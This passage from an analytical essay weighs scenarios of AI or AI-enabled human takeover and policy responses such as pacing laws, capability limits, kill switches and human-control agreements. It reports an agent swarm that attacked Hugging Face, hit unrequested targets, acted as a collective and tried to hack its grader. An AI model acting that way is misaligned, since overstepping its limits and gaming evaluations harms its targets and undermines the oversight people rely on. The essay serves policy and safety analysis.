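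Vinding's point about concentration has held up better. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Half a dozen close rivals are closer to the broad machine economy that Hanson had in mind than to a single AI that nobody saw coming, though they match neither. This could change if progress keeps accelerating, because a lead of a few months would then be a bigger advantage.

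Counting companies or copies could make power look more widely distributed than it is, because many separate systems might behave like one. Amodei was alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. He wrote that they acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

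### Which work suits which reading

| What "AI dominates" means | What the outcome mostly depends on | Work that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Software seizes power | The software's goals, and whether people can stop it | Alignment research, monitoring, computer security, ways to shut systems down |
| People rule through AI | Who commands the systems, and whether anyone can refuse | Military and government AI that follows the law, audits for secret loyalties, wide access to the best systems |
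| AI rises lawfully | Which rights AI has, and what AI citizens want | Rules on property, voting and copying; care over which minds to create |
| Humans lose influence gradually | Whether people keep their income, skills and real authority | Officials who can understand and overrule AI, broad ownership, measures of human influence |
| Brain emulations hold power | Who may copy whom, and who owns the copies | Laws on copying and ownership, tests of whether an emulation is faithful |

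Solving the problem in one row may do very little about the others. Even if alignment researchers fully solved the top row's problem, a president could use the resulting obedient systems to abolish elections. Preventing every sudden seizure of power would do nothing about the gradual losses of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Someone who expects trained software to determine the outcome before anyone can emulate a human brain has little reason to work on the bottom row.

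Vinding doubts that the best work always has to be about AI. People could instead build flexible resources, such as savings or a movement, and use them once they know more about which scenario they are in. They could also try to improve the context in which AI will develop, including values, institutions, diplomatic relations and collective knowledge. He counts these among the most promising options, though he doesn't dismiss technical safety or AI governance.

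Saving is attractive because nobody has to choose a row today. A fund that grows by 5% a year is about 2.65 times as large after twenty years. If a dollar does as much good then as now, saving is better than spending when the chance that the money can still make a difference is above 38%. Anyone who takes Amodei's account of 2026 seriously will put that chance lower than they would have in 2022, perhaps below 38%.

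Work on institutions and values is less sensitive to timing if it is useful straight away. For example, a strong norm that soldiers and officials may refuse illegal orders helps against a coup this year, and would make it more natural to demand that military robots refuse them too. But almost anything can count as improving values or institutions, so it is hard to tell good projects from useless ones.

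### Measures that help in one case and harm in another

Legal rights for AI are the clearest example of a conflict between priorities. An AI system that can own property, and expects to keep it, has less to gain from violence. But the same rights allow AI systems to gain power lawfully, as in Barnett's scenario.

Suppose that giving AIs legal rights would lower the chance that they seize power violently from 10% to 4%, but raise the chance that they become dominant lawfully from 5% to 40%. Someone who counts only violent seizures would see the risk fall by more than half, while someone who counts any dominance by AI would see it rise from 15% to 44%. They could agree on every number and still vote differently on whether to grant the rights. Barnett, who thinks a peaceful transfer of power would probably be good or neutral, would side with the person who counts only seizures. A legislature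 could reduce the conflict, but not remove it, by granting AIs property rights without the vote, since a rich AI could still pay for lobbyists.

Centralising development creates a similar problem, because it can reduce the risk of an AI takeover while raising the risk of a coup. Imagine ten companies that each have an independent 2% chance of releasing a system that takes over. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A single national project that was just as careful would have only a 2% chance, and without rivals it could be more careful. But whoever ran the project would have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which would make an AI-enabled coup easier. If centralisation raised the chance of a coup from 1% to 10%, the combined risk would still fall, from about 19% to 12%. If it raised the chance of a coup to 20%, the combined risk would rise to 22%.

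Obedience can also be dangerous, because a system that carries out any order from its owner will help that owner seize power, although it won't seize power for itself. Refusing illegal orders makes a system safer when its owner wants to become a dictator, but the system then has to judge when to disobey, and a misaligned system might judge badly.

The same difficulty affects plans for switching AI off. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems. This would help against rogue software. But if most of a country's hospitals, banks and police forces ran on AI, whoever could shut it down would have great power over everyone who depended on it. Freedom Bunker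 reports a related objection to Amodei's plans for regulation from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup. He complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

### Whether human takeover would be worse

How to settle these conflicts depends partly on whether a takeover by AI or by a person would be worse. Davidson (2025) leans towards a human takeover being worse, though many people assume the opposite, in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he describes as a rough research note.

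Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life sometimes still does. Developers can reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than society can monitor a person. Davidson found the models of the time nicer, more patient and more honest than people. He therefore expects future AI to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

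But neither an average human nor an average AI would take over the world, so he has to compare the ones that would. This could reverse the result, because the values of future AI are much more uncertain than those of humans. Suppose we score values from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and the scores follow a bell curve. Humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and only those that score below 30 try to seize power. The AI systems that try then average about 18, which is worse than the average of about 26 for the humans who try, even though AI systems score better overall.

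Davidson partly disagrees with this picture, because he thinks whether somebody seizes power depends less on how good their long-term goals are than on whether they respect laws, property and other people's freedom. An AI might have learned to care about human welfare but not to accept human control. A takeover would then show that the training for obedience had failed, but would be only moderate evidence that the AI's other values were bad. He also expects AI's goals to be recognisable to humans rather than wholly alien.

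Humans who would seize the world are more likely than most people to be narcissistic, ruthless or manipulative. Some might also be sadistic or want revenge, which seems less likely for AI. An AI able to take over would have to be extremely capable, so it might avoid disastrous mistakes that a human ruler would make. Davidson grants that a human could also avoid them by following AI advice, and that a ruler might behave better once secure, with nothing left to gain.

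His most important doubt is about how future systems will be trained. They may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward finishing the work, with only a little training in kindness. They could end up with drives such as making constant progress and avoiding anything unnecessary, and might use much of the future in ways that people would find worthless. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for this worry. According to Amodei, the agents also tried to hack into the grader evaluating their performance, which is roughly what we would expect from systems that care too much about their scores. The incident also makes it harder to rely on how pleasant models are in conversation.

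In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk often discussed this question while he was there, and that he and others concluded human takeover was probably better in expectation. He also thought readers were treating "might be worse" in the title as if it meant "will be worse in expectation".

Human survival is another reason to fear AI takeover more than human takeover. Even a cruel human ruler needs air and food, so he has a selfish reason not to boil the oceans, which was the main route to extinction in Greenblatt's estimate. Someone who cares mostly about whether humanity survives should therefore probably prefer a human dictator. But a vengeful ruler might create a great deal of suffering, so someone more concerned with the next billion years could reasonably agree with Davidson.

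This disagreement affects how to divide effort. The forecaster who gave 5% to a seizure by software and 10% to rule by a small group using AI should worry more about the small group unless she thinks a seizure would be more than twice as bad. If Davidson's argument persuades her only that the two outcomes are about equally bad, rule by a small group becomes her larger problem.

### Amodei's pacing plan

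Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, not just when they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
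- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones, except for safety work.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety.

Most of this protects against a seizure of power by software, especially a fast one. The waiting period is meant to give people time to understand each model before it builds a better one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car.

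Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous abilities are still six generations of Claude away. Over six generations, the 14-day waits in Anthropic's experiment would add up to 84 days. The 60-to-90-day waits in the proposed law would add up to between 360 and 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two, if well used, could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, the law might provide enough time, but the experiment would not. Both totals assume that companies wouldn't use the waits for work that would have taken that time anyway.

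The rest of the plan depends heavily on enforcement. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but suspects that an unwilling company could game any rules written for them. He says Anthropic itself has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another that it actually uses.

Amodei also fears people who rule through AI. In January he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and named AI companies as the next tier of risk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Evaluators inside a company might notice an executive building secret loyalties into its models, but they would be much less useful against a government that misused AI, because the government enforces the law.

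These two fears support opposite policies on how fast to develop AI. The danger of rogue software is a reason to slow down, but Amodei rejects a pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. If the American lead over China is six to twelve months, and the waiting periods delay American companies by twelve to eighteen, the lead disappears unless China also slows down. This is presumably why he combines the plan with controls on chip exports and an attempt to coordinate with China. Someone who feared only rogue software would still need the coordination but might not care which country was ahead.

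The plan does little about a lawful rise or a gradual loss of influence, although Amodei clearly opposes government by AI. In a statement that Zvi reproduces in *Being Against Handoverism*, Amodei compares it to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed for millennia that it makes better decisions. Even if they were right, he writes, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He also says it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to give people time to adapt to job losses. Zvi accepts that Amodei means this, but thinks the AI companies have no workable plan for keeping humans in charge of superintelligence. The only alternative he knows of that is less bad than handing over control is not to build it.

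Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed that alternative. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar replied to Amodei's essay by saying "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". A summary of their bill, quoted by WLRN, defines superintelligence partly by power, including systems that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The ban would also keep these systems away from a would-be dictator, at least if the government obeyed it. The definition also covers systems that match human cognitive performance, so it seems to include a faithful emulation of an ordinary person. Gradual loss might continue under the ban, since employers could still replace many workers with software that didn't meet the definition.

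### OpenAI's capability limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises their proposal to require companies to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. Passing the first would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models.

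They suggest measuring ability mostly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text; lower is better. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, and a model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is far beyond their understanding. This is close to the case of a minister who keeps the right to decide but approves whatever her software proposes, because she can't evaluate the alternatives. Limiting the gap in ability between AI and people could therefore slow some gradual losses of human influence as well as make a seizure of power less likely. It wouldn't prevent those losses, because a minister with too little time will also approve proposals from software no cleverer than she is.

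A limit of this kind does much less against rule through AI. A dictator could get by with a million obedient AI soldiers of ordinary intelligence, and perplexity doesn't measure how many copies of a model there are or whom they obey. In September, Altman warned that people might lose control of the future to AI, and also that one person or company might end up with too much power. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's answer to the second danger is a competitive ecosystem instead of a race with one winner. That fits badly with centralised development, even though a limit would be easier to follow with a single project.

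According to Altman's post announcing the idea, the limits could rise as confidence in safety increases and as human capabilities grow. If implants made people more capable, the permitted level of AI could rise too. Under Vinding's broad definition, those people might eventually count as AI, and a rule meant to keep humans in control would then allow AI to dominate. Whether this is a loophole or a success depends on whether the enhanced people are still "us".

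### American and Chinese statements on human control

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a broader account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI remains under human control.

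Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. If they enforced it, it would help most against software that seized power with a state's own weapons or started a war by mistake. Trump doesn't seem to have that danger in mind. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". After the summit he spoke of "joint guardrails" but also of a country winning, telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

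The agreement offers almost no protection against people who rule through AI. A president who ordered robot soldiers to arrest the opposition would comply with it, because a human would be involved in the military decision. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary accord between six AI companies and the White House includes audits and oversight by company boards. That accord might help slightly more. An independent board might stop a chief executive from using the company's models to gain power, but it would have no authority over a head of state.

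Human involvement can also become a formality. Suppose software proposes 480 strikes during an eight-hour shift and an officer has to approve each one, which gives her one minute per strike. A human takes part in every decision, as the agreement requires, but if she can't check the targets in that time, the software will in effect choose nearly all of them.
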